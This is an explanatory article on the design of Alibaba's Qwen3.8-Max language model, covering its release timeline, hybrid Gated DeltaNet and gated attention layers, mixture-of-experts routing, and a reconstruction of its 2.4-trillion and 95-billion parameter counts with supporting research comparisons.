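# Qwen3.8-Max: the architecture and design of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model

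## What is Qwen3.8-Max?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Qwen3.8-Max is among the largest whose dimensions are public, with 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It uses about 95 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. It accepts up to a million tokens of text, images or video at once and answers in text.

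In its launch statement, Alibaba (2026) listed the model's strengths as coding, everyday professional work, research and "long-horizon tasks", which have so many steps that they run for hours or days. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the model is meant to complete complex tasks alone over several days. To do this, it has to work as an agent, calling tools such as a code editor or a search engine, reading the results and choosing its next step, whereas an ordinary chatbot would answer once and stop.

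Qwen3.8-Max is the name of the hosted model, which Alibaba runs on its own servers and sells access to. The open checkpoint, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, is a set of weights (parameters) that anyone can download. Its name gives the number of total parameters, 2.4 trillion, and active parameters, 95 billion. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted model builds on the open checkpoint and adds vision input, among other features, while the open checkpoint handles only text. Most public information about the internals comes from that card. It describes the open checkpoint, but the layer counts and dimensions should also hold for the hosted model because it builds on the same weights.

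### Release dates

| Date in 2026 | Release | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Trial access for subscribers |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | The hosted model, for developers worldwide |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | The open checkpoint, for download |
| 2 September | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | An updated snapshot of the hosted model |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | The successor, hosted only |

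Alibaba timed the preview for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The company ranked its model "second only" to Claude Fable 5, the strongest widely available model from the American developer Anthropic, according to Feng's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. No one could check this claim at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted that the preview came without benchmark scores, a model card or a count of active parameters. Two days later, TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) still gave no details of the architecture or training data.

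Alibaba disclosed the figure of 95 billion active parameters when it launched the model on 3 August. It released the layer-by-layer layout with the weights on 12 August, the date given in Qwen's news list on GitHub. Some accounts put the launch on 2 August and the weights on 13 August, probably because of time zones.

The September snapshot changed only the hosted model. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* reports that Alibaba published no new weights with it, so the downloadable version did not change from August. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max after a limited preview that began on 11 November. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) lists 2.4 trillion total parameters for it, the same as Qwen3.8-Max.

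### The Max line

"Max" is Alibaba's label for the top model of a Qwen generation. Until August 2026, nobody outside Alibaba could run a Max model themselves. The company released smaller models for download and kept the largest one behind its own services, a pattern that goes back at least to Qwen-Max-0428 in 2024. By then Qwen had released a series of open models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, and it offered the larger Max model through a demo, an app and an API (a connection through which other programs send requests and receive answers). Qwen-Max-0428 is older than the January 2025 start date that the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives for the line.

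Later models kept the same arrangement. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* introduced a model with over a trillion parameters, available through the API and the Qwen Chat app. A preview of Qwen3.6-Max followed in 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* calls it a "hosted proprietary model". Qwen3.7-Max came out in May of that year, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also lists its weights as closed.

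Qwen3.8-Max is the first and so far only Max model whose weights Alibaba has released. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company did not release the weights of its successor. Outsiders can study the design of Qwen3.8-Max directly, because a released checkpoint comes with a configuration file that states the number of layers, the width of each part and the order in which they run. For a closed model, they have only what the company announces.

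### Tokens, parameters and layers

Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rare word is split into several, so "untranslatable" might become "un", "translat" and "able". Qwen3.8-Max's vocabulary has 248,320 entries, including a few unused ones, which developers commonly add to bring the total to a multiple that suits the hardware (248,320 is a multiple of 512).

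The model represents each token as a hidden vector, a list of 8,192 numbers. Together, the numbers encode what the model has computed about the token so far, but a person can't simply read a meaning off any single number. At first the vector encodes little more than which token it is. Later it also encodes the token's role in the sentence, what it refers to and what is likely to follow it.

Parameters are the numbers the model uses to transform these vectors. Most of them are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The basic operation is to multiply a vector by a matrix to get a new vector. A matrix that turns a vector of 8,192 numbers into another of the same length has 8,192 × 8,192 parameters, or about 67 million. The hidden vector changes with every token and every step, but the parameters stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

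A layer is one round of processing, and Qwen3.8-Max has 92 of them in sequence. Each layer has its own parameters and consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention is how a token draws on the tokens before it. In the sentence "Mira gave the letter to her brother before he left", for example, the model has to link "he" to "brother". Standard attention compares the hidden vector for "he" with those of all the earlier tokens and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. "Brother" might get 0.6, "Mira" 0.1 and the remaining words the rest. The model then mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "he", which now carries information about the brother. Attention is the only part of a layer that passes information between tokens. Of the 92 layers, 23 work in roughly this way (gated attention), while the other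 69 use a compact running memory of the text instead (Gated DeltaNet).

The feed-forward part processes each token separately. In its simplest form it computes W₂ · f(W₁ · x), where x is the hidden vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and f is a simple function that, for instance, sets negative numbers to zero. Without f, the two matrices would reduce to one and the layer could express far less. Researchers often think this part stores much of a model's factual knowledge. Qwen3.8-Max replaces the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the 2.4 trillion parameters are unused at any given step.

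### The path of one token

Suppose that the text so far ends in "The capital of France is", and follow the last token, "is".

The model first looks up the token "is" in its embedding table, which has one row of 8,192 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The row for "is" becomes the token's first hidden vector. The table has 248,320 × 8,192 parameters, or about 2 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the model's total.

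Then the vector goes through the 92 layers. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an analysis by the news outlet Tencent Tech, infers from the configuration file that Qwen3.8 keeps the fairly traditional wiring of Qwen3.5. In each layer the vector x goes through two updates:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + Experts(Norm(x))

"Norm" rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. The plus signs mean that attention and the experts each add a correction to the vector rather than replace it, so the vector for "is" receives 184 corrections over 92 layers. Along the way, attention brings in "France" and "capital", and the experts add what the parameters hold about the two together. Nobody programs this division of work, and it is much less tidy in practice than this description suggests.

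After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry. It does this with another matrix of 248,320 rows: multiplying the vector by a row, number by number, and adding up the products gives the score of that row's token. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

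where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, let "Paris" score 5, "the" 4 and "a" 2, with everything else so low that it hardly counts. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, and the probabilities come to 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%.

The program that runs the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. For the open checkpoint, Qwen recommends limiting the draw to the 20 most likely tokens and, among those, to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the example, "Paris" and "the" make up 96.5%, so "a" is excluded and "Paris" is drawn about 73% of the time. This randomness is deliberate, and it is one reason the same question can get different answers.

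The model adds the chosen token, "Paris", to the end of the text and repeats the whole path, starting with that token's embedding. The tokens of the user's prompt take the same path, but the model can process many of them in parallel because they are all known in advance. A long answer takes many rounds. The open checkpoint always writes out its reasoning before its answer, and for agent work Qwen advises leaving room for 262,144 tokens of reasoning and 131,072 tokens of final response, or 393,216 in total. Multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens ahead, reduces the number of full rounds.

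### Pretraining and post-training

All these parameters begin as more or less random numbers, and training gives them useful values in two stages.

In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and, in this family, images, and tries to predict each next token. The training program measures the error as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the invented numbers above, the error is 0.35 if the next token was "Paris" and 3.35 if it was "a". The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max but has not disclosed the training data for Qwen3.8-Max.

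Pretraining produces a model that predicts text very well but is not yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to answer, follow instructions and use tools. Developers usually show the model examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. This changes only the values of the parameters, not the architecture. TechNode describes Alibaba's September snapshot as a version with post-training for coding and office-style tasks.

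### Where the design came from

Very little in the architecture was new in August 2026. Alibaba first tried it in Qwen3-Next, a much smaller model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, released on 11 September 2025. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the team expected models to handle longer texts and have more parameters, and wanted a design that would keep both affordable. The design combined two kinds of attention with a very sparse mixture of experts, which uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. Qwen3-Max, the top model in the range, came out the same month but still followed the older Qwen3 design.

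The hybrid became the standard with Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026. LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) that the Qwen team used it from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Comparing Qwen3.8 with the Qwen model card for the first Qwen3.5 model shows what changed in between.

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 397 billion | 2.4 trillion | 6.0 times |
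| Active parameters | 17 billion | 95 billion | 5.6 times |
| Hidden vector | 4,096 numbers | 8,192 numbers | 2 times |
| Layers | 60 | 92 | 1.5 times |
| Vocabulary (padded) | 248,320 | 248,320 | none |

These figures suggest that Qwen3.8 is simply a larger version of Qwen3.5, and a rough calculation supports this. Doubling both the height and width of a matrix quadruples its parameters. Four times as many parameters per layer, with 92 layers instead of 60, gives about 6.1 times as many overall, which is very close to the actual growth. Wallstreetcn compares the designs and also concludes that Qwen3.8 scales up a hybrid design already proven in Qwen3.5 to Max size.

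## How does the model's attention work?

Qwen3.8-Max has 92 layers in 23 groups of four. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one gated attention layer, which makes 69 DeltaNet layers and 23 attention layers in total.

Gated attention can retrieve an exact detail from anywhere in the text, but each new token takes more computation than the last. Gated DeltaNet has a fixed-size memory, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets, but it loses some detail.

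### Standard attention and its cost

A standard attention layer multiplies each token's hidden vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors. The query encodes what information would be useful for this token. The key encodes what other tokens' queries can match, and the value holds the information that the token passes on. In the sentence about Mira and her brother, the query of "he" might encode something like "a male person mentioned earlier", which the key of "brother" would match well. The formula for all tokens at once is

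Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and d is the number of entries in a query or key (256 in this model). For a single token, the layer multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token so far. It divides the scores by √256 = 16 and converts them into weights with the softmax. Then it adds up the values in those proportions.

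Suppose that "brother" scores 48, "Mira" 16 and the other seven words, including "he", score 0. Dividing by 16 gives 3, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 67% for "brother", 9% for "Mira" and about 3% for each of the rest. Without the division, "brother" would get almost all the weight, because the softmax uses exponentials, which greatly magnify the 32-point gap between "brother" and "Mira".

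Attention takes a lot of computation because of the number of comparisons. The tenth token needs ten comparisons and the thousandth needs a thousand, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the text.

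### Gated attention

One such calculation is called a head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own query matrix, so one head can link pronouns to names while another matches brackets in code. According to Qwen's model card, each gated attention layer has 64 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. The layer therefore stores 2,048 numbers per token instead of the 32,768 that 64 separate sets would need. Query heads that share a set can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. Each query head outputs 256 numbers, and an output matrix converts the combined 16,384 back into a vector of 8,192.

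The gate comes just before that output matrix:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the heads, X holds the hidden vectors that enter the layer, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.9 lets most of the signal through, and 0.02 nearly blocks it. Since the gate depends on the current token, the same head can contribute a lot to one token and almost nothing to the next.

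*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Qwen researchers, compared more than 30 variants of this idea. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered the perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, while adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction error, −ln p, and a value of 6 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), one ungated model failed to train at all, while the gated version trained well.

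The gate also cut the first token's average share of all attention weight from 46.7% to 4.8%. The share was probably so high without the gate because the softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. With a gate, the head can shrink its whole output towards zero instead. To check this explanation, the team restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer shrink the output close to zero. The first token's share rose again to 45.1%, and about half of the improvement in perplexity disappeared.

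This may matter most for long texts. On RULER, which tests how well models find and combine information in long inputs, gated and ungated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, the length of the longest texts in their training. When the team extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues do not rigorously explain the difference, and even their 15-billion-parameter model was 160 times smaller than Qwen3.8-Max.

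### Gated DeltaNet, step by step

The gate improves standard attention but doesn't make it cheaper. The other 69 layers save work because they don't store earlier tokens separately. Each head has a single matrix S as its memory and updates it with every token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the update rule, which builds on a simpler method called linear attention:

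Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here t is the position of the token, and qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are its query, key and value, written as columns. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The memory starts out as all zeros, and oₜ is the output. Multiplying this out shows why it counts as attention:

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ)

The output is the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by how well its key matches the current query. This is standard attention without the softmax. Leaving out the softmax lets the layer add each token to S and then discard it, so the work per token doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

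A running sum can't replace an old value, though. Suppose each key has two entries and each value has one, so S is a row of two numbers. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) gives S = (3, 0), and a query of (1, 0) returns 3. Now the value changes to 5, as when a program assigns a new number to a variable. Storing 5 under the same key gives S = (8, 0), so the same query returns 8 instead of 5.

The delta rule fixes this by removing the old entry before it writes the new one:

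Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, and bₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. With bₜ = 1, the first term turns (3, 0) into (0, 0) and the second adds (5, 0), so the query returns 5. With bₜ = 0.5, it would return 4, halfway between the old value and the new. Entries under unrelated keys don't change. If the memory also held 7 under the key (0, 1), an update with bₜ = 1 would take it from (3, 7) to (5, 7). Each head is in effect a very small network that keeps learning while the model processes the text, because the rule is equivalent to one step of training with bₜ as the learning rate. The step adjusts S to reduce the squared difference between the value that S returns for the key and the value it should return.

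But the delta rule changes only one entry at a time, so it can't quickly clear the memory when the text moves on to something else. The last ingredient is a forgetting gate, aₜ, which shrinks everything in the memory at once. This gives the full rule:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) + bₜvₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Sₜ | Memory of one head after token t | 128 × 128 numbers |
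| qₜ | Query, used to read from the memory | 128 numbers |
| kₜ | Key, under which the head stores the value (scaled to length 1) | 128 numbers |
| vₜ | Value to store | 128 numbers |
| aₜ | Share of the old memory that the head keeps | One number from 0 to 1 |
| bₜ | How far the new value replaces the old one | One number from 0 to 1 |
| I | Identity matrix | 128 × 128 numbers |
| oₜ | Output of the head | 128 numbers |

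With a = 1, this is the delta rule, and with a close to 0, the head erases nearly everything it had stored. In the example, a = 0.9 and b = 1 would turn (3, 7) into (5, 6.3), replacing the first entry with its new value and shrinking the second by a tenth. If a stayed at 0.99, 37% of an entry would be left after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000.

Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 128 value heads, 16 query heads and 16 key heads, so eight value heads share each query and key. Every value head has its own memory of 16,384 numbers, or about 2.1 million per layer and 145 million across all 69 layers. The size doesn't depend on the prompt's length. One layer's memory is as large as the data a gated attention layer stores for 1,024 tokens.

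Applying the rule one token at a time would make training slow, because each update needs the result of the one before, and training chips are fast only when they do many calculations in parallel. Yang and colleagues therefore split the text into chunks. The layer processes all tokens within a chunk together, using large matrix multiplications, and passes only S on to the next chunk.

They also measured what the delta rule and the gate each contribute, using models with 1.3 billion parameters. In the tests, a model reads a long text with one item hidden in it and must recall that item at the end. Mamba2, an earlier design, has a forgetting gate but no delta rule.

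| Percentage correct | Repetitive text, 8K tokens | Number hidden in essays, 4K tokens | Long ID code hidden in essays, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule only (DeltaNet) | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gate only (Mamba2) | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Both (Gated DeltaNet) | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet does very well when there is little else to store, but real essays overload it because it can't clear anything out. Mamba2 loses information too soon. Gated DeltaNet is the best on both essay tests, but it found the long code only about a quarter of the time. At 8K tokens, its score for the hidden number dropped from 92.2 to 29.6, though the models had trained only on texts of up to 4K.

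### Why a fixed memory loses details

A head can keep two entries completely separate only if their keys are at right angles, like (1, 0) and (0, 1). With 128 numbers per key, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles, and a long text has far more tokens than that, so some keys have to overlap.

In the small example, S starts at (5, 0), and the model then stores 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with (1, 0). With a and b both at 1, the delta rule gives S = (7.4, 3.2). The new key correctly returns 7, but storing it also unintentionally changes the old key's result from 5 to 7.4. Gated attention avoids this problem because it keeps every key and value separate in the KV cache.

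The loss also shows up in real retrieval tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests on six sets of questions about documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, while a transformer (a model with standard attention in every layer) averaged 37.0%, even though Gated DeltaNet was better at predicting text in general. Two hybrids with some attention layers did better than either, averaging 39.0% and 40.1%.

Those hybrids used sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 2,000 or so tokens. The documents were cut to about that length, so the window covered each one in full and the test couldn't show what happens to details that fall outside the window. The paper also didn't compare different shares of attention layers, which is the comparison that matters for Qwen's pattern.

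### Why one layer in four

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared ratios of linear to standard attention layers in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, the family of fixed-memory methods that includes Gated DeltaNet. The ratio hardly affected general language ability, which varied by less than 1%, but recall nearly doubled between 24:1 and 3:1. At 3:1, most designs came close to the transformer's recall or beat it, and Gated DeltaNet reached its best score. They recommend ratios from 3:1 to 6:1. However, they tested nothing between 3:1 and a pure transformer, their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, and no text was longer than 4,096 tokens.

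The Chinese developer of the Kimi models filled in part of that gap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, used a refined version of Gated DeltaNet and gave each ratio the same amount of computation. The *Kimi Linear* results on held-out text were as follows:

| Linear to standard layers | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard only | 5.77 |
| 1:1 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 5.65 |
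| 7:1 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 5.82 |

The difference in performance between 1:1 and 3:1 is too small to mean much, but 3:1 needs only half as many standard attention layers, which take more compute. The team then trained a larger, 48-billion-parameter model at 3:1, and it beat a version with only standard attention on every task they tried.

Other teams have found the same ratio or one close to it. In *RWKV-X* (2025), small models with a different linear layer had the lowest error when about 25% of the layers used attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls 3:1 a sweet spot that the Kimi, Olmo and Qwen teams found independently, though this is doubtful for Olmo at least, because its paper cites the other two teams' hybrids. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that 7:1 also did well with large training budgets and used it for the bigger of its two models. The best ratio may therefore change with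 scale, and all of these tests used models far smaller than Qwen3.8-Max.

The Olmo experiment is the closest to Qwen's own design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each standard attention layer, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It needed 49% fewer tokens than the earlier Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On RULER, it scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 at 4K tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64K (76.9 against 70.9). A different way of extending the context raised the hybrid model's 64K score to 85.0.

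These are good results, but three quarters of Olmo 3's layers already used sliding windows, and Merrill's team replaced only those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet is better than sliding windows in those layers, but not how it compares with a model that uses standard attention in every layer.

Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. This result may not fully apply to Qwen, because the paper's version of Gated DeltaNet doubles b in the erasing step, while the Qwen3.5 version, on which Qwen3.8 builds, does not. Doubling b lets a write flip the sign of an old entry (3 becomes −3) as well as erase it, which helps a head keep track of something that switches back and forth.

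### How the two kinds of layer work together

Experiments on Qwen3.5, which has the same 3:1 layer pattern, suggest that the gated attention layers and the Gated DeltaNet layers both contribute to retrieval. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, the answer first became available at the 20th of 32 layers, which is a standard attention layer. The researchers then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before layer 20 from the first prompt into the second, at the final token only. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying from any other group of Gated DeltaNet layers had no effect. The Gated DeltaNet layers seem to compute what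 to look up, and standard attention then retrieves it.

Removing those three layers altogether cut layer 20's attention to the right entry from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers compensated, and the model still answered every question correctly. Disabling only the first Gated DeltaNet layer cut accuracy to 5%, because later layers depend on it to distinguish the words. These results come from short lists, so they show more about how retrieval works than about how well it holds up over a million tokens.

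### Evidence against hybrids

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built a large hybrid model and then returned to standard attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) concluded that linear attention alone can't retrieve well enough, but that a hybrid matches and even surpasses standard attention. A year later, the company's M2 models used standard attention in all 62 layers. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the earlier hybrid had performed as well as standard attention on common benchmarks, but at larger scale it showed "clear deficits" in multi-hop reasoning, where one lookup depends on the result of another. MiniMax also found the software for linear attention less mature.

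This is the most serious evidence against the design, because it comes from a company that had good reason to want the more efficient option to work. But it is hard to weigh because MiniMax gives no figures for these deficits. The report's detailed measurements are for hybrids with sliding windows, one of which dropped from 90 to 72 on a RULER task at 128K tokens but lost nothing at 32K. That result is weak evidence about Gated DeltaNet, which has no window that cuts off earlier tokens.

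The MiniMax hybrid was also a weaker design. Its linear layers faded old entries at a fixed rate and had no delta rule. It also had only one standard attention layer for every six or seven linear ones. When Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of update, recall stayed near zero even with standard attention layers added. Qwen's design has a better update rule and a higher share of standard layers, so it may well avoid MiniMax's deficits. But MiniMax saw those deficits only at larger scale, and the small experiments that favour a 3:1 ratio could have missed similar ones.

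Two more recent papers also find limits in multi-hop reasoning, such as working out who manages the person who wrote a certain file, which requires finding the author first. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that blocks with a single standard attention layer can chain lookups only if their capacity grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained hybrids with several arrangements and shares of attention, and none could reliably do two lookups in a row without writing out the first result.

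Qwen3.8-Max has two ways around this. First, it has 23 gated attention layers, so a later layer can use what an earlier one found. Zeng and colleagues found retrieval spread over a chain of attention layers in the larger Qwen3.5 models, although their task needed only one lookup. Second, the model can write the author's name in its reasoning and then search for the manager as a separate step. This takes more tokens but replaces one hard retrieval with two easy ones.

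## How can a 2.4-trillion-parameter model use only 95 billion per token?

Each of the 92 layers ends in a mixture of experts, which holds 513 small networks and runs only 11 of them for each token. The experts contain about 98% of the model's parameters.

### Inside an expert layer

Of the 513 experts in a layer, 512 are routed, meaning they run only when the router picks them. The router is a matrix with one row of 8,192 numbers for each routed expert. It scores the experts the same way the model's output matrix scores vocabulary entries, and the softmax turns the 512 scores into probabilities. The layer then runs the ten experts with the highest probabilities, multiplies each one's output by its probability and adds up the results.

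The remaining expert, the shared expert, runs for every token. The whole layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x) + σ(u · x)Eₛ(x)

where x is the hidden vector and the sum runs over the ten chosen experts. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its probability, and Eₛ(x) is the output of the shared expert. The last part of the formula is a gate like the one in gated attention: u is a learned vector, and σ(u · x) is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the shared expert contributes for this token. The formula follows the code for Qwen3.5, which the Japanese tutorial *Qwen3.5のモデル構造からMoEを理解する* explains part by part. Some implementations also rescale the chosen probabilities so that they add up to 1.

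Suppose a layer has only four routed experts and runs the two with the highest scores. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the first two experts run. If they output 10 and −2 for one entry of the vector, and the shared expert outputs 4 with its gate at 0.5, the layer's result for that entry is 0.64 × 10 + 0.24 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4, or about 7.9.

Every layer has its own router and experts, so a token passes through 920 routed experts in total. Each router chooses from about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten experts.

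Each expert is a feed-forward network with three matrices:

E(x) = W₃(f(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

W₁ and W₂ each turn the 8,192 numbers of the hidden vector into 2,048, and W₃ turns 2,048 back into 8,192. The function f(z) = z · σ(z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, f(3) is 2.86 and f(−3) is −0.14. The W₁ branch therefore controls how much of each number in the W₂ branch gets through. Each matrix has 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, about 16.8 million, so the three matrices in an expert have 50.3 million in total.

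### Rebuilding the two headline figures

Qwen's model card gives enough dimensions to check both the 2.4 trillion and the 95 billion.

| Part | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 92 layers × 512 (10 active) × 50.3 million | 2,370.8 | 46.3 |
| Shared experts | 92 layers × 50.3 million | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69 layers × 438 million | 30.2 | 30.2 |
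| Gated attention | 23 layers × 419 million | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 248,320 × 8,192 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Routers | 92 layers × 512 × 8,192 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | | 2,419.8 | 95.3 |

The two kinds of attention layer are almost the same size because three matrices of 8,192 × 16,384, with 403 million parameters in total, make up most of each. In a gated attention layer, these matrices produce the queries, the gate and the output. The keys and values add 17 million parameters. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the three matrices produce the values, a gate on the layer's output and the output. The queries and keys add 34 million parameters, and the numbers that control forgetting and replacement add 2 million.

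The count assumes that the input and output vocabulary tables are separate, that the gates are full-size matrices as in Qwen3.5, and that the shared expert is as wide as a routed one. The model card doesn't confirm any of these.

The released files support all three. The configuration file specifies the same model class as Qwen3.5, according to *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from vLLM, which makes a widely used program for running models. In its launch post, vLLM (2026) adds that the program ran the model without changes for a new architecture. The default settings in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe*, the documentation for the standard code, keep the two vocabulary tables separate and make the shared expert as wide as the others. vLLM's attention code doubles the width of the query matrix to make room for a gate, and Hugging Face's code for Gated DeltaNet has a gate matrix the same size as the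 value matrix.

The download size provides a separate check on the parameter count. The vLLM guide lists the 16-bit weights at 4.45 tebibytes, or about 4.89 trillion bytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2.446 trillion parameters, about 26 billion more than in the table. The difference is almost certainly the multi-token prediction component, which the table leaves out. One extra layer with its own attention and 513 experts would have 26.4 billion parameters. Without the large gate matrices, the files would total only 4.43 tebibytes.

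We can't tell from the file size whether the model has one vocabulary table or two, because a table of 2 billion parameters is smaller than the rounding error. With only one table, the active count would be 93.3 billion, so Qwen's figure of 95 billion fits two tables, both counted in full. That slightly overstates the parameters used per token, because the model reads only one row of the input table for each token.

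### Attention is small in storage but large in use

The attention layers hold 39.9 billion parameters, which is 1.6% of the model's parameters but 42% of those used for each token. Every token uses all of the attention parameters but only about 2% of the expert parameters.

Increasing the number of routed experts per layer from 512 to 1,024 would bring the total to 4.8 trillion parameters, but the model would still use fewer than 96 billion per token. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much computation goes into an answer.

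Running five routed experts per token instead of ten would reduce the active parameters by only 24%, from 95 billion to 72 billion, because attention and the shared experts would still run in full.

The same imbalance makes the model's file easier to shrink. For *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-Quark-MXFP4*, the chipmaker AMD compressed only the routed experts and left attention and the shared experts at higher precision. Compressing attention as well would have saved little space and risked degrading parameters that every token uses.

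### What sparsity saves, and what it doesn't

Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so Qwen3.8-Max performs about 190 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 4.8 trillion. The amount of computation Qwen3.8-Max does per token is much closer to that of a dense model with 95 billion parameters.

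These figures leave out the comparisons with earlier tokens in the 23 gated attention layers. Expert sparsity does not reduce these comparisons. They add little computation in a short text, but at around 124,000 tokens they take as many operations as all the active parameters together.

Using only 95 billion parameters per token does not reduce the memory the model needs. The experts a token will use aren't known until the router in each layer has scored them, so all 2.4 trillion parameters have to be quickly accessible. Fetching experts from disk for every token and layer would be far too slow for normal use.

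Even a short stretch of text uses most of the model. If tokens were routed to experts evenly and independently, 100 tokens would use 86% of the routed experts in each layer, and 1,000 tokens would use practically all of them. Real tokens are less independent, since a page of code probably uses some experts more than others, but the calculation shows roughly how quickly the share grows.

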